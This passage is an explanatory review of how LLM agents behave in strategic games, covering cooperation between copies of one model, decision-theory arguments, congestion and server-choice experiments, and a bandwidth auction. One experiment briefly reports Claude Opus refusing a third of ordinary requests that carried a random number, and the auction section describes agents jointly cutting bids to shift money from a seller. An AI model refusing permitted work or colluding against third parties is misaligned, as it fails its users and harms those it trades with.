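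GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and battle of the sexes, where players want to match but prefer different actions. In Ana and Ben's table, scores in that range would mean about as much cooperation as tossing a coin would produce. The comparison is rough because the study's tables have different payoffs and up to ten actions per player. The averages also can't distinguish instances that randomise from a model that cooperates fully in some trials and defects in others.

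Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. Its average over all the scored types was 0.99 with three actions per player and 1.00 with six. Since no score can exceed 1, it must have scored at least about 0.9 in the three-action prisoner's dilemma and 0.97 in the six-action one. Its average was lower at some other sizes, down to 0.77 with four actions, so it may have defected more in those games. Most of the open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, and larger models did not consistently score higher.

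**When copies must differ.** Suppose Ana and Ben each get 1 if their agents book different time slots and 0 if both book the same one. If both agents pick the first slot with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. The symmetric equilibrium achieves 1/2, so two agents with the same strategy cannot score above 0, the score for matching that equilibrium. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in games of this type, which in the booking example would mean choosing the same slot more than three times in four. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in battle of the sexes.

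Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a player number or any other signal to break the tie. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the same type of game, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation because two identical strategies could not reach that score in the booking example. The researchers queried the instances as Player 1 and Player 2. If each instance could tell which player it was, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would be enough to separate them, and the open models could have used it too.

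Only the open-weight models played the team games, because of the cost. Two teams of two or three agents, all running the same model, faced each other. With two actions per agent, the best score in the public goods version was 0.25. With three actions, nearly all the models scored about −0.25 in the same game, which is worse than equilibrium.

The two-player results don't isolate the effect of facing a copy, because every instance knew it was facing the same model and none faced an unidentified partner. Some of the cooperation may therefore reflect a general tendency to cooperate, like GPT-4o's, rather than a response to playing a copy.

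### What a score above Nash means

Sinishaw and colleagues describe a positive score as beating Nash, but the baseline is only one equilibrium, and often a poor one. The table applies their formula to games from earlier sections.

| Game | Outcome | Is it an equilibrium? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video call | Both pick the old service | Yes | 0.25 |
| Video call | Both pick the new service | Yes | 1 |
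| Stag hunt | Both order alone | Yes | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Both join the bulk order | Yes | 1 |
| Chicken | One driver swerves | Yes | −0.04 |
| Chicken | Both swerve | No | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Yes | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | No | 1 |

In the video-call game, the baseline is the mixed equilibrium, in which the call often fails. Agents that settle on the old service beat that baseline, even though they are playing the worse of the two pure equilibria. Agents that score a perfect 1 are also playing an equilibrium. In chicken, a pair can play an exact equilibrium and score slightly below 0.

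In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the other games, the only equilibrium scores 0, so a higher score means that at least one agent gave some probability to a dominated action. Gemini's high scores in coordination games and the stag hunt are compatible with Nash equilibrium and show that the model picks good equilibria. But its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, under an instruction to maximise its own reward, contradicts the equilibrium prediction.

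### Whether copies have a reason to cooperate

In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, Hofstadter (1983) argued that rational thinkers who face the same problem should expect to reach the same answer. Each can then disregard the outcomes where they choose differently. That leaves mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality, and he meant it to apply to strangers who recognise one another as rational as well as to exact copies.

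Superrational players share a strategy but can take different actions. In Hofstadter's column, a trillionaire offers twenty thinkers a prize that is awarded only if exactly one of them claims it. The superrational plan is for each to claim it with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one claim about 38% of the time. By the same reasoning, two copies that need different time slots should each toss a coin. The Gemma models would have scored about 0 if they had tossed coins.

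Evidential decision theory gives a related argument that also covers imperfect copies. It recommends the action that one would expect to do best after learning that one had chosen it. Let r be the probability that Ben's agent makes the same choice as Ana's, whichever choice that is. Then

- cooperating has an expected payoff of 2r;
- defecting has an expected payoff of r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r.

Cooperation is better if r is above 3/4. With r = 0.95, it is worth 1.9 and defection 1.1.

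Causal decision theorists reject the calculation because it treats Ana's agent as able to affect what Ben's agent does. Ben's agent runs separately, and whatever it chooses, Ana gets 1 more if her own agent defects. When r is high, her agent's choice is good evidence of what Ben's agent will do, but doesn't influence it.

The dispute has the same form as Newcomb's problem, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) discusses alongside the dilemma between twins. A person can take only an opaque box, or take both the opaque box and a box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000. People who take only the opaque box usually get the $1 million, but taking both boxes gets $1,000 more whatever is already in them.

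Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether Ana's agent may treat the choice of Ben's agent as fixed when comparing its own options. If the agents were deterministic copies with identical inputs, they could not choose differently, so "Ben's agent cooperates and mine defects" would be impossible. A causal theorist can admit this and still hold that a choice should be judged by what it causes.

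Much of the disagreement disappears if one person controls both agents. A developer that sets the same probability p of cooperating for both gives each user 1 − p + 2p = 1 + p. The developer should choose full cooperation on either theory, because its decision changes both agents. Ana writes instructions only for her own agent, so her decision does not change Ben's.

Copies of a language model are also less tightly linked than deterministic twins. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time on a given prompt, and two instances have independent random seeds. They make the same choice 82% of the time, but for anyone who already knows the 90% figure, one instance's choice is no evidence about the other's. The evidential argument applies to someone who doesn't know how the model tends to behave, which normally includes the instance itself. If it notices itself leaning towards cooperation, it learns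 something about the model and therefore about its copy.

### Which equilibrium concept to use when choices are correlated

If the agents reason causally, correlation doesn't change the prediction for the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that receives a signal to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, whatever it infers about the other agent, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Correlation does matter for these agents in games without a dominant action, such as the video-call game.

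The Nash test checks whether one agent would gain by switching strategies while the other doesn't. If the agents reason evidentially, this is the wrong test for close copies, because they are unlikely to choose differently. For symmetric games, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a test that depends on a similarity b between 0 and 1. An agent considering a switch assumes that its counterpart will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the current strategy. A shared strategy is a "b-similarity equilibrium" if, on that assumption, no switch would raise the agent's expected payoff.

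In Ana and Ben's case, when both agents cooperate, each gets 2. An agent that considers defecting expects b · 1 + (1 − b) · 3 = 3 − 2b, which is less than 2 if b is above 1/2. When both defect, each gets 1, and an agent that considers cooperating expects 2b, which is more than 1 if b is above 1/2. Cooperation is therefore the only b-similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/2. At b = 0 the test is the same as Nash's, and at b = 1 it selects the strategy that does best when everyone uses it, as Hofstadter's argument does.

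(The evidential threshold was 3/4 and this one is 1/2 because they treat a mismatch differently. With r, a counterpart that doesn't match does the opposite. With b, it sticks to what it was already doing.)

Kundu and colleagues prove that when n players have the same b, switching together from such an equilibrium to any other shared strategy would raise each player's payoff by at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the payoff range. This guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. With b = 0.95, the fraction is 5% for two players but about 26% for seven. For values of b strictly between 0 and 1, some games have no b-similarity equilibrium, whereas every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how models behave and don't try to settle whether an ideal agent should reason this way.

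*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar result by starting from agents' beliefs. In its "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent's predictions must match what actually happens, but an agent may treat its own action as evidence about the others. Mutual cooperation between twins is one such equilibrium. Each twin believes that if it defected, the other would too, and because neither defects, neither sees evidence against this belief. A causal theorist would say the belief is still false. If agents treat their own actions as uninformative about the others, the concept reduces to a form of Nash equilibrium. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents that plan optimally with foundation models consistently settle on cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They propose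 an "embedded equilibrium" to replace Nash's. Their agents infer from behaviour how similar the others are.

Causal reasoners can also have a reason to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), players choose policies, and each policy responds to a signal of how much the two policies differ. A player that changes its policy changes the signal, which can change the other player's action. Defection is then no longer dominant, but only because the signal has turned the dilemma into a different game.

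### Why some studies find constant defection

Tewolde and colleagues found no cooperation in newer models, while Sinishaw and colleagues found a good deal. Both studies' prompts specify a selfish goal and a single round, but they differ mainly in the information they give about the other player.

| Study | Goal in the prompt | Information about the other player | Later rounds | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
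|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | None | Another participant | Uncertain | Most direct-answer models cooperate; most reasoning models defect |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximise points | No mention of similarity | None | Newer models defect throughout |
| Sinishaw and colleagues | Maximise own reward | Runs the same model | None | Varies from partial to nearly full cooperation |
| Kundu and colleagues | Maximise own points | Decision-making is X% similar | None | Depends on X and on the model |

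Kundu and colleagues provide the best evidence that this information matters, because they varied only that and kept the rest of the game the same. Using Ana and Ben's payoffs, they asked each of nine models for a strategy ten times at each level of similarity. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

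The models' written reasoning fits the evidential argument better than altruism. In another language model's classification, the reasoning often appealed to the agent's own payoff and rarely to the users' total. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. Calculations of expected payoffs usually assumed that a counterpart that didn't match the agent would defect. If X is the probability of a match, cooperation then has an expected payoff of 2X and defection 1, so cooperation is better when X is above 50%. A few calculations assumed that a counterpart that didn't match would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%.

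The other two newer models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, typically reasoning causally that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100%. So the prompt explains much of the difference between studies, but the choice of model matters too. GPT-5.6 Luna's partial cooperation with its copies could come from the wording, the payoffs or a change between OpenAI's models, and the only way to find out is to test the same model with both prompts.

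Believing that the other player is the same model may also encourage cooperation less than believing that it reasons the same way. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected to share reasoning, not on whether they shared a model. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) found that models sometimes cooperated less when told they were playing themselves. They told models in a 20-round public goods game that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. (The second statement was false in the two-player games.) When both players were instructed to maximise their own payoff, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more, out of 10, if told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less. Rewording the prompts shrank most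 of these differences to well under a point.

More capable models may be more open to the evidential argument. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which linked greater capability to more favourable views of evidential decision theory. But an agent that accepts the argument still needs a good estimate of similarity, and current models are poor at judging whether they have one. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when the prompt said a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested treated it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

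Real scores did not solve the problem either. Kundu and colleagues measured how often different models gave the same answers on existing tests, then had them play the game using those rates as similarity scores. The same models' average payoff ranged from 1.02 with scores from hard exam questions to 1.73 with scores from moral dilemmas. When the models judged similarity themselves from one another's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores even on the exam questions, where their answers often differed. An agent that cooperates this readily is easy to exploit. If Ben's side invents a high score and his agent defects, Ana gets 0.

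## Fifty agents on two roads

Many self-interested drivers can reach the same kind of bad equilibrium as two agents in a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. In a modern version, 1,000 drivers choose between a wide road and a narrow one. The wide road always takes 1 minute. The narrow road takes x/1,000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. All 1,000 drivers therefore take it, and each spends 1 minute, for a total of 1,000 minutes. If 500 drivers took each road, the narrow road would take only half a minute and the total would be 250 + 500 = 750 minutes. The price of anarchy is 1,000/750 = 4/3.

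The even split would halve the journey for 500 drivers and leave the other 500 no worse off, so the equilibrium is not Pareto efficient. But the even split isn't stable, because a driver who leaves the wide road to join the 500 on the narrow one saves about half a minute. The switch slows each of those 500 by a thousandth of a minute, which adds up to half a minute. Each further driver who switches saves less time than the others lose in total.

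### When a new road makes everyone slower

In 1968, Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make the equilibrium worse. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a version with 18 drivers and two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where each driver's cost is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, where the cost is always 210. The narrow stretch comes first on the upper route and last on the lower route. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and every driver's total cost is 90 + 210 = 300.

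Suppose a free link lets drivers go from the upper route's narrow stretch straight to the lower route's narrow stretch, avoiding both wide ones. Even with all 18 drivers on it, a narrow stretch costs only 180, compared with 210 for a wide one. Using the link is therefore the dominant strategy, so everyone uses it, for a total cost of 180 + 180 = 360 each. If only a few drivers had used it, the link could have reduced the average cost to about 298 at best.

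*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites observations of the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) describes a similar effect from a 2018 paper by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who showed that telling some drivers about more routes can make traffic worse overall.

AI agents can fall into Braess's trap too. Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play both versions of the game for 40 rounds, and varied how the prompt described earlier rounds. When each agent read a full transcript of everyone's choices and its own payoffs, an average of 4.7 agents used the link. When each agent read a short summary of its own choices and how much better it could have done, the average was 17.7. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, it was 14.8. The summary made the agents better at finding the equilibrium,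 so each paid close to 360.

Without the link, agents that read transcripts did worse than agents that read summaries. In a typical round, only about 15% of them were on the less crowded route, compared with about 40% of the agents that read summaries. A round with 15 agents on one route and three on the other has an average cost of 340, compared with 300 for an even split. Agents that fail to reach a good equilibrium can therefore have costs nearly as high as agents that reach a bad one.

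### How bad a traffic equilibrium can be

These are all congestion games, in which players choose resources such as roads, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) summarises the main bounds for delays that rise in a straight line with traffic. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network, so Pigou's two roads are a worst case. If there are finitely many drivers and each one noticeably affects the traffic, the general bound rises to 5/2, but for simple layouts such as parallel roads it is again 4/3.

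The bound depends heavily on travel time rising in a straight line with traffic. If the narrow road in Pigou's example took (x/1,000)¹⁰ minutes, driving it would take almost no time until it was nearly full. All 1,000 drivers would still take it, but the optimum would send 213 of them to the wide road and cut the total to about 285 minutes. The price of anarchy would be about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises.

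There is also an unusually strong reason to expect equilibrium in congestion games, from work by Robert Rosenthal in 1973. Suppose we add up the travel times each road would have with one driver, with two, and so on up to its actual number, and then add the sums for all the roads together. When one driver changes roads, this total changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. Drivers switch only to shorten their own trips, so each switch lowers the total. The total cannot keep falling forever, so drivers who switch one at a time must eventually reach an equilibrium. The argument fails if many drivers switch at once, as agents that run the same model often do.

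### Fifty copies of one model

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested a game in which N commuters choose between two identical roads. A road with n commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. With 50 commuters, an even split takes everyone 60 minutes, which is the lowest possible average. The even split is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched would be the 26th driver on the other road and take 61.6 minutes.

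If the agents cannot arrange who goes where, each can toss a fair coin. That is also an equilibrium, with an average time of 60.8 minutes. An agent that tosses a coin is equally likely to join either group, so its expected time is 60.8 minutes whatever the other 49 do, and no equilibrium of this game can give an agent a longer average time. The same limit applies if the agents meet every day and can reward or punish one another, since each can still toss a coin every day. The price of anarchy is therefore only 60.8/60, or about 1.01.

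The researchers ran 50 separate instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, without extended reasoning, for 60 rounds. Each instance saw its own road and travel time for each of the last five days, and a daily traffic broadcast. The researchers prompted it to consider its expected travel time on each road and how the other drivers might react. They tested four versions of the broadcast, with ten runs of each.

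| Broadcast | Median travel time | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost every agent changes roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | Weaker swings between the roads |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes | About 96% of agents stay on the crowded road |

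The warning made the commute about half an hour longer. On a day when 47 agents took one road and three took the other, each of the 47 spent 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one of them had switched alone, it would have been the fourth on the other road and spent 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. That would have saved it 68.8 minutes, so the split is not a Nash equilibrium. The average of 95 minutes also rules out an equilibrium, because no equilibrium here can average more than 60.8 minutes. It also exceeds 80 minutes, the most that the general 4/3 bound would allow.

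More experience did not correct this, and all ten runs were still stuck when the researchers extended them to round 100. In matched runs with 20 agents, the few agents that tried the empty road and had a fast trip went back to the crowded one the next day.

The agents' written reasons suggest why. In one run, 89% of them mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. In level-k terms, a level-1 driver follows the tip, and a level-2 driver avoids the named road because it expects the others to follow the tip. Avoiding that road would be right if most of the others were level 1. When all 50 agents reason this way, the named road stays empty, the next broadcast names it again, and the agents repeat the mistake.

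The warning is only part of the problem, because agents that received no broadcast did just as badly. After a slow trip, nearly all of them switched roads, which moved the crowding to the other road. Even with the bare tip, the average trip took longer than the 60.8 minutes expected if each agent chose its road by coin toss.

More information didn't reliably help either. When the researchers added yesterday's travel times to the warning, the average fell from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the bare tip raised it from 64 to 80. In another test, they replaced the warning at round 31 with travel times. At least 96% of the agents then switched to the empty road together and filled it, although later rounds were much better.

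Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when everyone got travel times, 95 when everyone got the warning, and 65 when five got the warning and 15 got travel times. About 70% of agents with travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with about 4% of warned agents. A group in which three in ten agents are warned therefore splits about evenly between the two roads.

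### Other models and more reasoning

The warning also added time for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 3 and 5 minutes respectively. Both already tended to avoid the named road after the bare tip, choosing it about a quarter of the time, and they chose it 13% of the time after the warning. Neither met the researchers' full definition of being stuck on one road, though three of the five Claude runs narrowly missed it.

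Reasoning gave mixed results. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 91.5 minutes without reasoning, 70.0 with a low reasoning setting and 74.7 with a medium one. But the newer GPT-6 Luna did worse when it reasoned. Without reasoning, it averaged 67.8 minutes after the bare tip and 78.4 after the warning. At its default medium setting, it averaged 92.4 after the bare tip and 89.5 after the warning. It got stuck in all ten of those runs, including the five with no warning, so it apparently thought of the other drivers' reactions without being warned.

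These results show that reasoning doesn't reliably prevent models from getting stuck, but with five runs per setting, they don't establish which models will.

### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues also had 240 people play 40 rounds in groups of 20. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when the broadcast gave travel times and 61.8 when it gave the tip and warning. These groups did about as well as in the coin-toss equilibrium, where 20 players tossing independently average 62.0. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

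People reached this balance partly because they disagreed about how to use the broadcast. Of those who got the warning and answered a questionnaire, 38 said they usually took the faster-looking road, and 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch. Their choices also showed lasting differences of this kind. After a warning, 98 of 100 agents chose the road it named less than a tenth of the time, compared with only 11 of 120 people.

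The comparison with people is imperfect. The people earned a bonus for short travel times and, unlike the agents, were not asked to think about how others would react. That instruction may have encouraged the reasoning that misled the agents.

### Who pays when agents and people share a road

The researchers then put people and GPT agents in the same groups of 20, again with the tip and warning. They ran eight groups with each mix of people and agents.

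| Agents in the group | Average for everyone | Average for people | Average for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 | 80.2 |

With 15 agents, the people gradually learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and by the last ten rounds they chose it 95% of the time. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, each agent spends 80 minutes and each person 40. The people are playing a best response, since a person who switched roads would spend 84 minutes, but the agents are not, since an agent that switched alone would spend 44.

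Average travel time was much lower in groups that included people than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but most of the remaining delay fell on the agents. If the agents had been driving for users, those users would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as people who chose for themselves. With ten agents, an operator that watched only the overall average of 61.9 minutes would have missed a gap of more than nine minutes between the two groups. The times were scores in a game, though, so the experiment doesn't show that real users of such agents are worse off.

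### Nine jobs and two servers

The same team found a similar loss when agents had no warning or other hint about what the others might do. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one computing job to finish before a deadline. In the final round, nine agents each chose between server A, which could process six jobs, and server B, which could process two. Server A had recently failed and recovered. An outdated report still listed it as down, but the agents also saw a record of a successful request, which showed it was working.

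If all nine choose A, it processes six jobs and B is idle. Each agent then has a 6/9 chance of success, but any one of them could guarantee success by switching to B, so this is not an equilibrium. Seven agents on A and two on B is an equilibrium, and it completes all eight jobs that the servers can handle. If the agents can't divide up the roles, there is also an equilibrium in which each picks A with probability 0.81, which completes 7.29 jobs on average. The best average they could get from any probability they all share is only slightly higher, at 7.40.

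GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs each. The fifth model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, made the opposite mistake. It sent most of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs. The prompt had left out how many agents were still competing, so the researchers told Luna and Haiku that there were nine. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna chose B more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another, so there was no net effect.

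Another test separated the effect of similar inputs from the effect of the quality of the agents' information. The researchers added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
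|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol sent 160 of its 216 requests to A when groups shared a number and 158 when they did not. The overall split between the servers was almost the same, but whole groups tended to move together when they shared a number. A shared signal can support a correlated equilibrium that splits traffic, but only if different agents receive different instructions.

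This is strong evidence that acting alike caused much of the loss in these two models. But the remedy did not work for every model. Haiku ignored the numbers and kept choosing A, Luna hardly changed, and in a separate test Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule worked better for Haiku. When the prompt told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Haiku and Sol always did so and completed an average of 7.46 jobs.

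Acting alike also does no harm when there is enough room. Haiku still sent everything to A, and lost nothing, when six jobs were waiting instead of nine or when it could try again in a second round.

### When everyone has the better model

Users might hope to avoid such crowds by paying for a more capable agent. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested this with the minority game, in which an odd number of players each pick one of two sides. Those on the less popular side gain a point and the others lose one. Eleven agents played, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

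A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and six Pro agents scored 0.33 points less. Six agents that favor the same side form a majority of the eleven, so they tend to lose whichever side they choose. The researchers had calculated that six Pro agents would be behind by 0.30 points if they all followed one rule, but ahead by 0.36 if they split between the sides as well as possible.

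When all eleven agents ran Pro, they lost an average of 0.40 points each per round. When all eleven ran Flash-Lite, the weaker model, they lost 0.26. Some loss is unavoidable because the losers always outnumber the winners. If all eleven players chose by tossing fair coins, which is an equilibrium in this game, they would lose about 0.25 each per round. The Flash-Lite groups roughly matched that result, while the Pro groups did worse.

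Private random numbers did not restore the Pro agents' advantage. The numbers made the agents' choices less alike in two of the three mixed groups with several Pro agents, but few choices followed the number. The study is a pilot with one to three runs per setting, and the single Pro agent's lead is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The loss with six Pro agents is clearer, but it shows only that they shared a habit, not that they were good at predicting the others.

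*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven very small language models that repeatedly competed for a resource with room for one to six of them. Each model forecast demand, and a program turned the forecast into a probability of trying to use the resource. When there was room for more than about half the agents, groups of different models that learned from their results rarely overloaded it. When there was less room, they overloaded it more often than they would have if each agent had tossed a coin. With room for only one, a group that also formed alliances overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% if each agent had independently tried with probability 1/7.

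Johnson recommends identical, cheap agents when resources are scarce, but the results don't support choosing agents for being identical. The best result for an "identical" group comes from a calculation in which each agent tosses its own coin, weighted to match the capacity. In another calculation, identical agents that also learned did worst of all. Independent choice kept overloads down, and running different models did not guarantee that agents would choose independently.

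High overload doesn't prove that these agents missed an equilibrium, either. An agent scores a point for trying when there is room or holding back when there isn't, and otherwise loses one. Suppose there is room for one, two agents try and five hold back. If either of the two held back instead, there would be room and it would still lose a point. The other five already score a point each, so no agent can gain by switching. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though the resource is overloaded. The agents' points total 3, compared with −5 if exactly one agent tries. The scores leave out the harm to anyone who needs the resource to work, so the agents can score well while everyone else gets a bad result.

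Larger models can fail in this kind of game too. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), even the best set-up with language models overloaded the resource much more often than the 31.25% expected from coin tosses, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. But Chong and colleagues point out that the models also differed in their prompts and in how much they explored, so size may not be the cause.

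### Changing incentives or changing responses

Some of these losses occur at an equilibrium, and others occur because the agents fail to reach one. We can distinguish them by calculating the most that any agent could gain by switching roads while the others stay put, since at an equilibrium no agent can gain this way.

| Situation | Result | Best possible | Gain from switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
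| Pigou's example, everyone on the narrow road | 1 minute on average | 0.75 minutes | None |
| Braess's paradox, everyone using the link | Cost of 360 | About 298 on average | None |
| Fifty agents split 47 to 3 | 91 minutes on average | 60 minutes | 68.8 minutes |
| Nine agents all choosing server A | 6 jobs | 8 jobs | Chance of success rises from 67% to 100% |

The first two cases call for different incentives rather than smarter drivers. On Pigou's narrow road, a toll that drivers dislike as much as half a minute of delay would make the even split an equilibrium. Closing the link in Braess's network would bring the cost back down to 300.

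In the last two cases the incentives are already right. The agents were passing up a saving of 68.8 minutes, and a toll on the crowded road would add only a little to that. They need to respond differently from one another, or respond better to what has happened. Leaving out the warning, sending it to only some agents, and giving each agent a different number all helped in at least some models without changing the payoffs. Ezaki and colleagues suggest testing groups that combine different models, which they have not yet done.

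## Agents that bid for bandwidth and set quantities

In a market, money that one side saves is usually money that the other side would have received, so agents that escape a Nash equilibrium can make all their own users better off and still harm the people those users trade with. This differs from congestion, where nobody gains the time that 47 agents lose by crowding onto one road.

### An auction for shares of a link

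Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents both need capacity on a network link. Each agent submits a bid, pays that amount, and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. If Ana's agent bids 3 and Ben's bids 1, Ana gets three-quarters of the capacity. Frank Kelly proposed a market of this kind for communication networks in 1997, and computer scientists call the rule the proportional-share mechanism.

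Let the whole link be worth 2 to each user, and half of it worth 1. If Ana's agent bids x and Ben's bids y, Ana's payoff is

2x/(x + y) − x.

Raising x increases the net payoff until the value of the extra share per unit of bid, 2y/(x + y)², falls to the unit cost of 1, so (x + y)² = 2y. Ben's agent has the same condition with the bids swapped, (x + y)² = 2x, so the two bids are equal and 4x² = 2x. In equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5, and each user gets half the link and nets 0.5.

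If both bid 0.1 instead, each user still gets half the link but nets 0.9. This isn't stable, because Ana's agent does best against a bid of 0.1 by bidding about 0.35, which wins 78% of the link and nets her 1.21, while Ben's payoff drops to 0.35. Even lower bids would be better for both users but also unstable. If Ben's agent bid nothing, Ana's could win the whole link with the smallest possible bid.

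### What the prompt supplies

Yao and colleagues gave this auction to agents running Google's Gemini Pro and varied the instructions.

| Instructions | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise the payoff from this round only | The agents best-respond and settle at the Nash equilibrium, with small deviations |
| Maximise the total payoff over a stated number of rounds | The agents change their actions slowly and explore little, so the result depends on where they start |
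| No information about the number of rounds | The agents waver between short-term and long-term play, and the pattern varies by model |
| Maximise the total payoff over ten rounds, with advice on cooperating | The agents lower their bids together, towards their joint optimum |

The last prompt contained detailed advice, including an explanation that if all the bidders cut their bids by the same factor, each keeps its share at a lower cost. It set a low-bid state as the goal and suggested signalling with a bid well below the equilibrium. It instructed the agent to match an opponent that bid low and to punish one that took advantage.

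In one run, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 while the second cut to 0.2. The first agent won only a third of the link, but its payoff rose from 0.50 to 0.57. It kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that the second agent would soon see that they could earn 0.90 each if both bid 0.1. The second agent was earning 1.13, so the first was giving up a good deal of payoff in the hope that the second would match its bid.

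This shows that agents can carry out a cooperative scheme written for them. It is much weaker evidence that they would invent one, since the prompt contained the scheme's purpose, opening move and enforcement rule. The long horizon alone did not produce the same result.

With more than two agents, cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. They still cooperated if they saw each agent's action, but they behaved erratically if they saw only the total. Yao and colleagues find this difference irrational, because an agent's payoff depends on the others only through the total, and they take it as a sign that a notion of fairness is built into the models. A simpler explanation is that agents that see only the total can't tell who bid low, so they don't know whom to match and whom to punish.

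### Whose welfare rises

Yao and colleagues call the low-bid outcome the social optimum, which they define as the highest total payoff for the agents, a total that excludes the seller.

| Bids | Two bidders' net payoffs | Seller's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 each | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |

Both users value the link equally, so it creates a total value of 2 however they divide it. Lower bids move 0.8 from the seller to the bidders without creating any surplus. The price of anarchy is 2 if welfare includes only the bidders' payoffs, because their joint payoff can get arbitrarily close to 2. It falls to 1 if welfare also includes the seller's revenue, which means the equilibrium is already efficient.

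Someone who prefers the low bids, for example because the seller is a monopolist and the bidders are poor, is making a judgement about who should have the money. Lower bids would save resources only if bidding itself used them up, as when two teams spend weeks on rival applications for the same grant.

### What selfish bidding can waste

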